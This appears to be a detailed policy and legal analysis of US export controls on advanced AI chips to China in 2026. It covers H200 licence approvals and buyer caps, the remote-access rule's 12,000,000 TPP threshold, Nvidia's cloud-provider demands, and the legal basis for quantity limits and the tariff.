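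### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon publishes its list of Chinese military companies under a 2021 defence law. The list includes companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, and companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology and industry to strengthen its armed forces. A listed company faces limits on doing business with the Pentagon, but the listing does not itself prohibit exports to it. BIS can therefore license chips for Tencent without breaking the January rule if it accepts that Tencent is not a military end user under the EAR.

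The two definitions differ, but they overlap enough to make the approvals awkward. The Pentagon says that these companies contribute to China's defence industry, while the licence depends on an assurance that they do not intend to support military uses. The Pentagon also reviews licence applications, so it could have objected.

The Pentagon put Tencent on the list in January 2025, almost a year before Trump allowed H200 sales, so officials knew of its status when they approved 150,000 chips. All four companies are on the 2026 list, but Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. The criticism that Commerce ignored an existing designation does not apply to those buyers, though whether it should review their licences now is a harder question.

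### Intermediaries with empty offices

A licence may name companies that assemble or install the chips for the final user. The New York Times visited some of them, and Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. One was New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that Commerce had approved to build H200s into servers. The office at the address it gave, in a Beijing industrial park, was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the property managers had no record of the company. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. In September the newspaper had found that the office of another approved company, Maginfra, appeared unused. Analysts link Maginfra to the server maker Inspur, which is also on the Entity List.

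Brian Mast, the House committee's chairman, called both companies "fake" and suspected they were fronts for smuggling. Neither an empty office nor a link between owners proves smuggling, and New Matrix would not be on the Entity List merely because its owners had connections to a listed firm. But a reviewer who checked the address would have had good reason to ask more questions. The committee says Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. A rating that is the same for Tencent and for a new company with no visible premises does not help officials decide which buyers to investigate.

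BIS told the New York Times that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. It also pointed to $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and to more than 90 enforcement officers it had hired in 2026. Those measures could deter or punish diversion after a sale, but they do not show how reviewers assessed New Matrix and Maginfra.

Lawmakers have also examined Nvidia's checks on buyers. In early December 2026 Jensen Huang told them that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks, according to Mark, who cites Reuters. Teter had also helped obtain the H200 licences. Lawmakers then questioned Teter and said his testimony contradicted Huang's account.

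### Where the buyer allowances come from

The January rule sets no limit per company, so if a standard buyer allowance exists, it comes from practice.

Reporters have given two figures for the cap on each Chinese company. Bloomberg reported on March 2, 2026 that officials were considering 75,000 H200s, while James reported in August that it was up to 100,000. The released records fit 75,000 better. Alibaba received approval for exactly that number, and Tencent and its subsidiaries for exactly twice as many. AMD's total of 300,000 is four times 75,000. Baidu and BYD received approval for fewer than 75,000, which is consistent with a maximum of that size if they asked for less or officials cut their requests. None of the four buyers had approval for 100,000.

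Officials therefore probably worked with a standard maximum of 75,000 chips, though this is an inference from a few round numbers. Tencent's figure suggests the maximum was flexible. Officials may have counted a subsidiary as a separate buyer, or allowed 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. Either way, a large company could get more chips than a small one by dividing its orders. The 100,000 figure could also be accurate for licences BIS granted after May.

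BIS issues a licence to the exporter, not to the Chinese company. If Nvidia, AMD and a server maker each obtained a licence to supply the Shanghai cloud company, it could buy up to the combined total of all three. To limit that total, officials would have to add up the licensed amounts themselves, because the rule does not require an exporter to know what its competitors have sold to the same buyer.

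Counting buyers is difficult for a similar reason. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, which relays a Reuters report from May, names Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn. Lenovo and Foxconn make servers, so they may have wanted the chips for other companies. According to the New York Times's sources, about two dozen Chinese firms had approval to buy or handle H200s by November, and BYD, Baidu and Tesla's Shanghai business could each receive tens of thousands of chips. That matches the records for Baidu but not for BYD, which had approval for only 4,000 in May. Either BIS approved more for BYD later or the sources were wrong.

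No published rule sets the allowance, so officials can change it from one application to the next without announcing it. This lets them allow more chips to buyers they trust more. But a company that receives 4,000 chips cannot tell whether officials applied a general policy or had concerns about that company. Congress could not compare buyers until it obtained the records.

### Nvidia's objections to the terms

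The government told Nvidia in late January 2026 that it would approve H200 sales to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but two weeks later Nvidia had still not accepted the licence conditions. Freifeld (2026) reported this for Reuters in *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, citing a person familiar with the matter. Nvidia objected to the government's draft customer-screening requirement and to other terms. It was also negotiating over licences for other Chinese companies.

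The requirement is meant to keep the Chinese military from using the chips. It also makes Nvidia certify facts it can't easily observe, such as who rents computing from ByteDance and where a finished model's weights go. ArentFox Schiff warns exporters of "certification risk" in the title of its note. An exporter that signs a false certification can face penalties, so Nvidia had a reason to want narrower wording even if it shared the government's aim.

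Nvidia also disputes that the military would want the chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". That argument is reasonable for weapons that need a secure supply of parts for decades, but weaker for a military laboratory that wants to rent H200s for a few months to train one model.

If BIS treated the ByteDance licence as approved before Nvidia accepted the terms, some of the 879,868 chips in the released records may have been covered by licences that Nvidia was not yet willing to use. After the committee published the figures, Nvidia said the review had lasted more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

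### Delays and pressure to speed up approvals

Chipmakers had complained for months that BIS was too slow. The bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Tom's Hardware summarised. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on examining nearly every application personally. When companies complained, he told them to call him to get a licence approved, according to people cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Some in the industry thought his involvement contributed to the backlog.

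In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). The accounts of delay and haste can both be true, because an official who handles nearly every application can hold some back and push others through.

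The chair of the Operating Committee may overrule another department, which can then appeal, so overruling a department does not in itself breach the process. The allegation would be more serious if staff approved licences before the dispute reached the committee, or if departments lost their chance to appeal. It is unclear from the anonymous accounts whether either happened, or who the buyers were.

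Stanciuc's article includes no reply from Commerce. Asked about the released records that week, a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". Commerce told Reuters that it follows the January rule, which it said "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Neither statement answers the allegation, since officials can consult other departments and then overrule them.

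The pressure that The Information described also appears to be more recent than the released records. Its sources spoke in November of "recent months", while the records end on May 11. Any chips covered by licences that Kessler hurried through over the summer and autumn would therefore be in addition to the 879,868 that Congress has disclosed.

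## Limits on how much computing data centres sell to Chinese companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy enough licensed chips can rent computing from a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this by regulating the suppliers. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19, before the public could comment. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

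The restriction is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. BIS required a licence for the chips, depending on what their owner will do with them, but not for the rental itself. Before shipping servers to a cloud company in Japan, Nvidia now has to consider who will rent them.

In the rule's preamble, BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented computing to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It says in its press release that the aim is to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on shipping chips.

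The restrictions cover data centres in any foreign country, and the list of countries under a US arms embargo applies only to where their customers are headquartered. A data centre in Texas that rents chips to Alibaba is not affected, because delivering chips to Texas is not an export. Some early coverage, including CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), wrongly described the restrictions as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

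### What the exporter has to know

The exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the data centre will supply Chinese companies above the threshold. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company ignored what it knew or avoided finding out more. For example, if a Malaysian operator ordered 10,000 H200s and its brochure named a large Chinese internet company as its main tenant, Nvidia could not avoid the licence requirement by choosing not to ask about the tenant.

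An exporter that asks and gets a false answer is in a better position than one that doesn't ask, provided nothing else looked suspicious. BIS therefore expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

The rule uses the same test of headquarters and ultimate parent as the controls on chip sales, so computing rented to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore counts. Computing rented to a Singaporean start-up with Chinese founders and no Chinese parent does not seem to count. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by renting to a reseller it knows will pass the computing on to a Chinese company.

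BIS also closed off another common exemption, the *de minimis* rule, which normally leaves a foreign product outside the EAR if only a small share of its parts are American. Morrison Foerster points out that companies cannot rely on this rule when they know a covered chip is going to such a data centre, even if the chip is already in a foreign-made server.

### Counting to 12,000,000 TPP

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of every chip. The EAR included this method for licence applications before the new rule, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Under this method, the limit for H200s is 757 chips.

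Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips reach the threshold much sooner. Nvidia's specifications for the DGX B200, a server with eight B200 chips, give a speed of 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is 9,000 trillion per chip, or 4,500 trillion on dense data, so the TPP of one B200 is:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000

An operator can rent out 333 of these chips before it reaches the threshold. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks are slightly faster, at 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 40,000 TPP.

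| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips without exceeding the threshold | Their total TPP | Total with one more chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 11,984,824 | 12,000,656 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 11,988,000 | 12,024,000 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 | 12,000,000 | 12,040,000 |

Each GB200 rack holds 72 chips, so four full racks stay under the threshold and five exceed it. A modern AI data centre can contain hundreds of racks.

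Computing power at the threshold is still enough for serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so DeepSeek's cluster had about 2.7 times the computing power that now triggers the requirement. With 757 H200s running equally efficiently, the same training would take about five months instead of two. The threshold would slow down a company that wanted to repeat that work on rented chips, but would not stop it. Training the largest models of 2026 on that many chips would take far too long.

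TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. If the threshold is taken literally, renting 800 H200s to a Chinese company for a weekend exceeds it, but renting 700 for three years does not, even though the longer rental provides several hundred times as much computing.

It is also not entirely clear whether the 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. One passage of BIS's preamble refers to computing supplied to "an entity", while others refer to "companies", and the law firms' summaries differ in the same way. If a data centre rents 100 H200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, together they have access to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but each has only about 1.6 million. Adding the customers together makes more sense, because the requirement depends on what the data centre supplies. An operator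 that counted each customer separately would be taking a considerable risk.

### Linked data centres

BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose an operator rents Chinese companies 500 H200s in Johor, Malaysia, and another 500 in Singapore. Each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP. The requirement applies only if the two sites are linked, which brings the total to 15.8 million. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

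The threshold applies to each data centre, so a Chinese company can also rent from several operators. If it rented 700 H200s from each of five unconnected companies, it would have 3,500 chips, or about 55 million TPP, and none of the five would exceed the limit. Training a single model across distant sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Running a finished model for many users is much easier to divide among sites. The threshold therefore limits training more than everyday use, which fits BIS's aim of keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models.

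A customer might connect the five sites with its own software. BIS could then argue that the sites were linked, but the operators might not know about the connection. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects in the public comments.

### Changes of use and existing services

A data centre's customers can change after the chips arrive. An operator in Japan might buy 5,000 H200s to serve Japanese carmakers, lose those customers a year later and rent the chips to a Chinese company. Nvidia would have done nothing wrong, because it would not have known about this when it sold the chips.

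If a data centre operator starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, it must obtain a licence before the change, whether or not it took part in the original purchase. This is because the EAR cover "in-country transfers", which include a change in how someone uses a controlled item, even if the item stays in the same building. The requirement applies even to foreign companies that may never have dealt with BIS.

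Data centres that were already supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by that date is not enough. A disputed application can take 90 days or longer, so an operator that applied in December could miss the deadline through no fault of its own.

BIS warns that operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat to cut off an operator's supply of new chips is unusual, because companies that break the EAR normally face fines or prosecution. The likely reason is that when an existing service continues, nobody exports the chips and their use stays the same, so BIS has less legal basis for calling the service a violation. The threat could still work, since few cloud companies could stay competitive for long without new American chips.

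A separate clause gives 30 days' grace to some shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other AI systems.

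The exemption could matter a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, whose app TikTok depends on recommendations. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 H200s abroad to rank videos, and the data centre's operator would not need a licence for that use. If the company then moved 1,000 of the chips to training a chatbot, it would be using 15.8 million TPP for a purpose outside the exemption, and the operator would need a licence.

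The operator may have trouble telling whether a customer is using the chips for recommendations or for a language model, because both can run on the same chips and cloud companies usually avoid looking at what their customers run. An operator could ask the customer to promise in the contract that it will use the chips only for recommendations. Whether that promise is enough depends on what else the operator knows, such as whether the customer has announced a new language model.

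The exemption also appears to cover existing services, because BIS mentions it in the preamble directly after the 90-day deadline. Morrison Foerster says operators need to examine how the exemption and the deadline interact.

### How officials review applications

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, so a data centre that crosses the threshold can continue to serve Chinese customers only if officials approve.

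This is more lenient than the treatment of physical exports. A Chinese company that wants to install its own H200s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, while a Malaysian company that wants to rent it the same chips gets case-by-case review. The difference is larger for Blackwell chips. A B200's TPP is above the 21,000 limit in the January rule, so an application to ship even one to Beijing faces a presumption of denial. But a Japanese data centre can rent 333 of them to a company in Beijing without a licence under section 744.24, and BIS may approve more.

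One reason for the difference is that a government can order a data centre in Japan to disconnect a customer, but it cannot retrieve a chip from Beijing. Another is that renting leaves the chips with a company that has its own interest in staying on good terms with the US government. Even so, the two sets of rules are still not closely aligned, although BIS presents the new one as bringing them into line.

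The rule narrows the loophole, but Chinese companies can still rent America's most advanced chips below the threshold, and above it with permission. Supporters in Congress have overstated what the rule does. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said these chips are "simply not for sale" to China.

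### Licences for five more countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, meaning that chips are sent on to a place or user the US government has not approved. Some in Washington suspect this happened with chips that Nvidia sold to the cloud company Megaspeed.

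Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in the five countries, since local competitors have to wait for a licence to buy the same chips. But an American company's data centre in Malaysia still needs licensed chips if it supplies Chinese companies above the threshold.

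The table shows how the two requirements combine for an order of new H200s. It assumes that no exemption for recommender systems applies.

| Owner and location of the data centre | H200s rented to Chinese companies | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan | 500 | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | 5,000 | Yes, because of the threshold |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
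| American company in Malaysia | 500 | No, if the exporter reports the sale |
| American company in Malaysia | 5,000 | Yes, because of the threshold |

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If a government tolerates evasion of the rule, BIS threatens to restrict imports from its country, require more licences or lower the country's status in the US export control system. Companies involved in the evasion could be added to the Entity List.

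Singapore said the day after BIS released the rule that it was seeking "trusted access" to advanced chips, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after new U.S. curbs* (2026). That wording suggests Singapore hopes to negotiate better terms for itself more than to challenge the rule. The power to add countries to the list may include the power to remove them, but BIS's summary does not set out how a country could get off it.

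### Nvidia's 51 percent demand

About two weeks before BIS released the rule, Nvidia reportedly set its own limit. The Financial Times reported on November 3, 2026, citing five people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, adds that the demand applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia had not imposed such a restriction before.

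Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed on the demand orally. No written version is known, so its exact terms are uncertain. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian account of the Financial Times story, states that the demand covered all of Nvidia's cloud customers, not only those in Asia.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. The company told AFP that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide" and that US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology. This is an argument for selling widely and does not explain why Nvidia would limit its customers' business.

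Accounts of the report also disagree about what the 51 percent measures. Stan and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describe it as a share of services or business, while *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls it a share of revenue. These measures can give different results. If a provider rents 48 percent of its chips to Chinese companies and charges them 20 percent more than its other customers, it meets the demand when Nvidia counts chips but fails when Nvidia counts revenue, because about 53 percent of its revenue is Chinese.

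### A share of revenue compared with an amount of computing

The amount of computing that a given share represents depends on the operator's size, while the government's threshold is the same for every operator. Two imaginary operators illustrate this. Each has only H200s, runs them as one data centre and charges all customers the same price, so the share of its chips used by Chinese companies equals the share of its revenue that comes from them.

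| | Large operator | Small operator |
|---|---|---|
| Total H200s | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| H200s rented to Chinese companies | 10,000 | 700 |
| Revenue from outside China | 90% | 30% |
| Meets Nvidia's 51 percent demand? | Yes | No |
| TPP supplied to Chinese companies | 158,320,000 | 11,082,400 |
| Above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold? | Yes | No |

The large operator easily meets Nvidia's requirements, but exporters need a licence to send it chips because it supplies more than 13 times the threshold. Exporters need no licence on that ground to send chips to the small operator, but Nvidia would refuse it a new contract on these terms, even though the large operator supplies Chinese companies with 14 times as much computing.

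The two limits are about equally strict for an operator with 1,545 H200s, because 49 percent of its chips is 757, about the number that triggers the licence requirement. Nvidia's demand is stricter for smaller operators, and the government's threshold is stricter for larger ones. Most of the computing is in large data centres, so the government's threshold affects far more of it. Under Nvidia's demand alone, the large operator could rent 49,000 H200s to Chinese companies, nearly 65 times the number that triggers the licence requirement.

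Operators can also meet a limit on revenue share by increasing their other sales. If the small operator kept its 700 Chinese rentals and increased its other rentals from 300 chips to 729, it would satisfy Nvidia, and Chinese companies would have as much computing as before. A provider with a large storage or web hosting business might not have to change anything, if Nvidia counts that revenue.

To get under the government's threshold, the large operator would have to stop renting at least 9,243 H200s to Chinese companies or divide its Chinese business among 14 or more unlinked data centres. Both options would be expensive. An absolute amount is the better measure if the purpose is to limit the computing that Chinese companies can use. A share makes more sense for a supplier that wants to show that its customers are not mainly serving China.

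An exporter that ignores section 744.24 breaks US law, but it can apply for a licence to exceed the threshold. A cloud provider that ignores Nvidia's demand risks losing its supplier, though it breaks no law, and it can appeal only to Nvidia.

Cloud providers seem to have taken the demand seriously. Udinmwen's article describes foreign providers as scrambling and quotes the reaction that "it will definitely hurt business". According to Tom's Hardware, operators would have to track what proportion of their business comes from Chinese companies. This tracking would also help them comply with the government's rule, which would require much the same information about their customers.

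Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, was asked about Nvidia before BIS released its rule. She said she did not know of the Financial Times report, but that China wanted a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for firms of all nationalities.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it was applying Commerce's remote-access rules worldwide. The announcement's passage on cloud access mentions only those rules, not a 51 percent share, so it is unclear whether Nvidia still enforces its own demand. Nvidia also said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its software to verify where the chips are.

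### The dispute over earlier rentals

Chinese companies had rented American chips abroad for years before November 2026, and lawyers disagree with BIS about whether all of those rentals were legal. Officials can penalise operators and exporters for past violations even if they comply with the new rule.

The companies' best evidence is BIS's own advice. In January 2009 the bureau concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have required a licence. On this view, BIS created a new restriction in November, and operators had done nothing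 wrong before then.

BIS calls the restriction "a logical extension of existing controls", noting that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world for a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on what it means for chips to be "for" a Chinese company. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H200s in 2025 and rented them by the hour to hundreds of customers, some of them Chinese. The chips were for the Malaysian company's cloud business, and the 2009 opinion allows the rentals. Suppose instead that it bought all 5,000 because a Chinese company had chosen the equipment and already agreed to lease the chips for their whole working life. One could reasonably argue that those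 chips were for the Chinese company from the beginning, and that the exporter needed a licence if it knew about the lease. The advisory opinions are less helpful here because they dealt with selling computing, not with exporting hardware for a known user.

Earlier in 2026, BIS issued guidance on chips for Chinese-owned companies. It said that genuine data centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips, according to the trade-law note *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. An operator could cite this to show that it had acted in good faith, but the guidance would help less if the operator had bought its chips on behalf of a single Chinese tenant.

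The companies have the stronger case on ordinary cloud rentals, because BIS had told them in writing that its rules did not cover the service and had not withdrawn that advice. Wiley Rein reads the new rule as abandoning only part of the old position, because computing sold below the threshold is still largely unrestricted. Nvidia supports legislation that would explicitly authorise the remote-access rules.

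## What the law allows on quantity limits and payments

The US government can limit the number of chips an export licence covers, and it can probably tie that number to sales in the United States. It has much weaker grounds for taking a share of the revenue from exports. The Export Control Reform Act gives the Bureau of Industry and Security broad power to set licence conditions but bars it from charging for applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

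### The power to set conditions

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code) lets the Secretary of Commerce attach "conditions or restrictions" to licences. Congress did not list the permissible conditions, and it also let the Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

Quantity limits are a routine condition, since every export licence states a quantity. In January 2025 BIS wrote that it would generally license no more AI chips than the purchase order specified. The buyer allowances therefore have a firm legal basis, even though officials set them without a published rule.

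The remote-compute threshold relies on a related power, under which BIS may list end uses that threaten national security and restrict exports for them. BIS defined this end use partly by amount, as renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

BIS must use its powers for the purposes Congress set. According to the U.S. Code, these include keeping goods out of foreign military programmes, preserving American military superiority, carrying out foreign policy and strengthening the defence industrial base. Congress also wrote that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and that officials should restrict exports only as far as necessary.

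### Tying Chinese sales to American ones

Most licence conditions address a risk that comes from the buyer, the destination or the use. The US-sales cap is unusual because it depends instead on how much American customers buy, and they have no part in the sale. Suppose Nvidia has reached its cap and the Shanghai cloud company wants another 50,000 H200s. Nvidia cannot supply them under the favourable review policy until Americans buy another 100,000, even though those purchases don't change the Shanghai company's owners, customers or security arrangements.

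BIS can still connect the cap to ECRA's purposes. If military strength depends partly on relative computing power, a ratio is a reasonable way to pursue BIS's stated aim of keeping China's capabilities from overtaking America's. But the cap counts only one model of chip, which weakens this argument. American purchases of H200s are a poor measure of the American lead now that most American customers buy Blackwell.

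A poor fit probably doesn't make the cap unlawful. BIS could have kept the presumption of denial for every H200, and an exporter can still apply under that older policy instead of accepting the cap. It would be hard to argue that BIS may refuse nearly all sales on security grounds but may not allow a limited number of them.

The supply certificates, which protect American orders and factory capacity, are harder to justify. They resemble export controls that keep scarce goods at home, and ECRA does not include scarcity among its purposes.

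### Short-supply controls

Congress used to give the executive branch a separate power to limit exports of scarce goods. In the summer of 1973, for example, the Nixon administration embargoed soybeans and then licensed only half the quantity exporters had contracted to ship. The Export Administration Act of 1979 continued this power in section 7, "Short Supply Controls".

The rules made under section 7 are still in part 754 of the EAR. *Short Supply Controls*, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes them as implementing laws "not based on national security and foreign policy grounds". The few goods still covered include some petroleum products from naval reserves, unprocessed western red cedar, and horses exported by sea. BIS refuses licences for horses bound for slaughter, so that control has little to do with scarcity. BIS generally denies licences for cedar logs from federal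 or state land but approves them for logs from private land, Indian land and public land in Alaska.

These controls apply to every destination, including Canada and Britain, because an exported log is unavailable to American sawmills wherever it goes, while the January 2026 rule's conditions apply only to China and Macau. The older rules also let an industry group that uses scrap metal petition BIS for export controls if exports have caused a shortage or raised prices, and the group can ask for a public hearing. The January rule gives no such right to an American company waiting for AI chips and relies on the exporter's own certificate.

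Congress repealed section 7 when it passed ECRA in 2018. One could argue that BIS therefore lost the power to reserve goods for American buyers and cannot regain it by calling the condition a security measure. The argument has some force where the certificate protects buyers with no connection to security, such as shops waiting for gaming cards.

BIS justified the certificates on national security grounds as well as scarcity, writing that a loss of factory capacity could be "detrimental to U.S. national security interests". ECRA (section 4815 of the U.S. Code) also requires officials to consider how an export would affect the defence industrial base and to deny a licence if the harm would be significant. Officials may therefore consider domestic supply when they judge an export. The certificates go further than that test, but they are probably lawful for chips that matter to American AI development.

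### The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas

The closest precedent for the US-sales cap is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and set quotas in TPP for countries that fell between close allies and China, such as India and Poland. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, had no quota. Chinese companies were also outside the quota system, because officials would review their applications under a presumption of denial.

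Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), each of these countries could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume approval up to that amount and deny applications beyond it. A country that gave the US government suitable assurances could receive up to twice as much. The law firm Perkins Coie put the basic quota at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which is about how many H200s it would cover.

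Under an exception for small orders, a buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, counting shipments from all exporters. The buyer had to certify that it was under the limit and tell BIS when it reached the limit. The rule treated a corporate group as one buyer. These provisions addressed problems that the 2026 buyer allowances do not solve, since several exporters can each hold a licence to supply the same Chinese company.

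Data centre operators that passed a security review could get separate quotas, which grew each quarter. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that BIS set these quotas about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need.

| Quota | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
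| Approved operator, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country with assurances, at most | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Approved operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), approved operators' chips did not count towards the country's quota. Even so, if Tencent took its 2026 allowance of 150,000 chips in H200s, it would receive about three times India's entire basic quota for three years.

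BIS planned to limit the share of AI computing power that the largest cloud companies could place in certain countries. A company from the United States or an allied country could get a worldwide authorisation if it kept no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of the other countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. If it owned a million H200s, it would have to keep at least 500,000 at home and could put up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with at most 70,000 in any one country there, such as India.

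This half-at-home requirement resembles the US-sales cap because both tie the amount allowed abroad to the amount in the United States. Gibson Dunn wrote that a requirement of this kind "has no precedent within the EAR". But the half-at-home requirement concerned chips that one company owned and could move. A cloud company that wanted more capacity in India could build more in Virginia. Under the US-sales cap, Nvidia has to wait for its American customers to order more.

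BIS never enforced the quotas. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Morrison Foerster also notes that when BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, it kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips. No court ruled on the quotas, so they are weak evidence that the US-sales cap is lawful, but they do show that two administrations with very different policies thought ECRA allowed limits of this kind.

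### The 15 percent share and the 25 percent tariff

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China in exchange for licenses to sell them. Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that it would have owed about $1.1 billion on those sales.

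The deal's legal basis was unclear from the start. Tom's Hardware reported that month that the White House had conceded it was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, called the payment in effect an export tax, though neither the companies nor the administration used that term.

Trump raised the figure to 25 percent when he announced the H200 sales in December 2025. This time the payment took a different form, a 25 percent tariff that Trump imposed on January 14, 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Section 232 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

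The tariff covers very few chips. According to Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026), a law firm's note, it applies to chips in two narrow ranges:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

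The H200 is in the first range and AMD's MI325X is in the second. The H100's memory is too slow for either range, so the tariff doesn't apply to it.

Importers also pay no tax on chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer electronics, industry or government. That leaves few chips to tax except those that will be re-exported. H200s for China are the main example, because they must pass through the United States for testing before they go to the buyer.

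Suppose the Shanghai cloud company buys 50,000 H200s at $27,000 each, for a total of $1.35 billion. The table shows what the government would collect. Customs officers charge duty on a chip's declared import value, which may differ from the price the Chinese buyer pays, so the last row assumes a lower value of $20,000.

| Payment | Value per chip | Payment per chip | Payment on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
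| 15 percent of revenue | $27,000 | $4,050 | $202.5 million |
| 25 percent tariff | $27,000 | $6,750 | $337.5 million |
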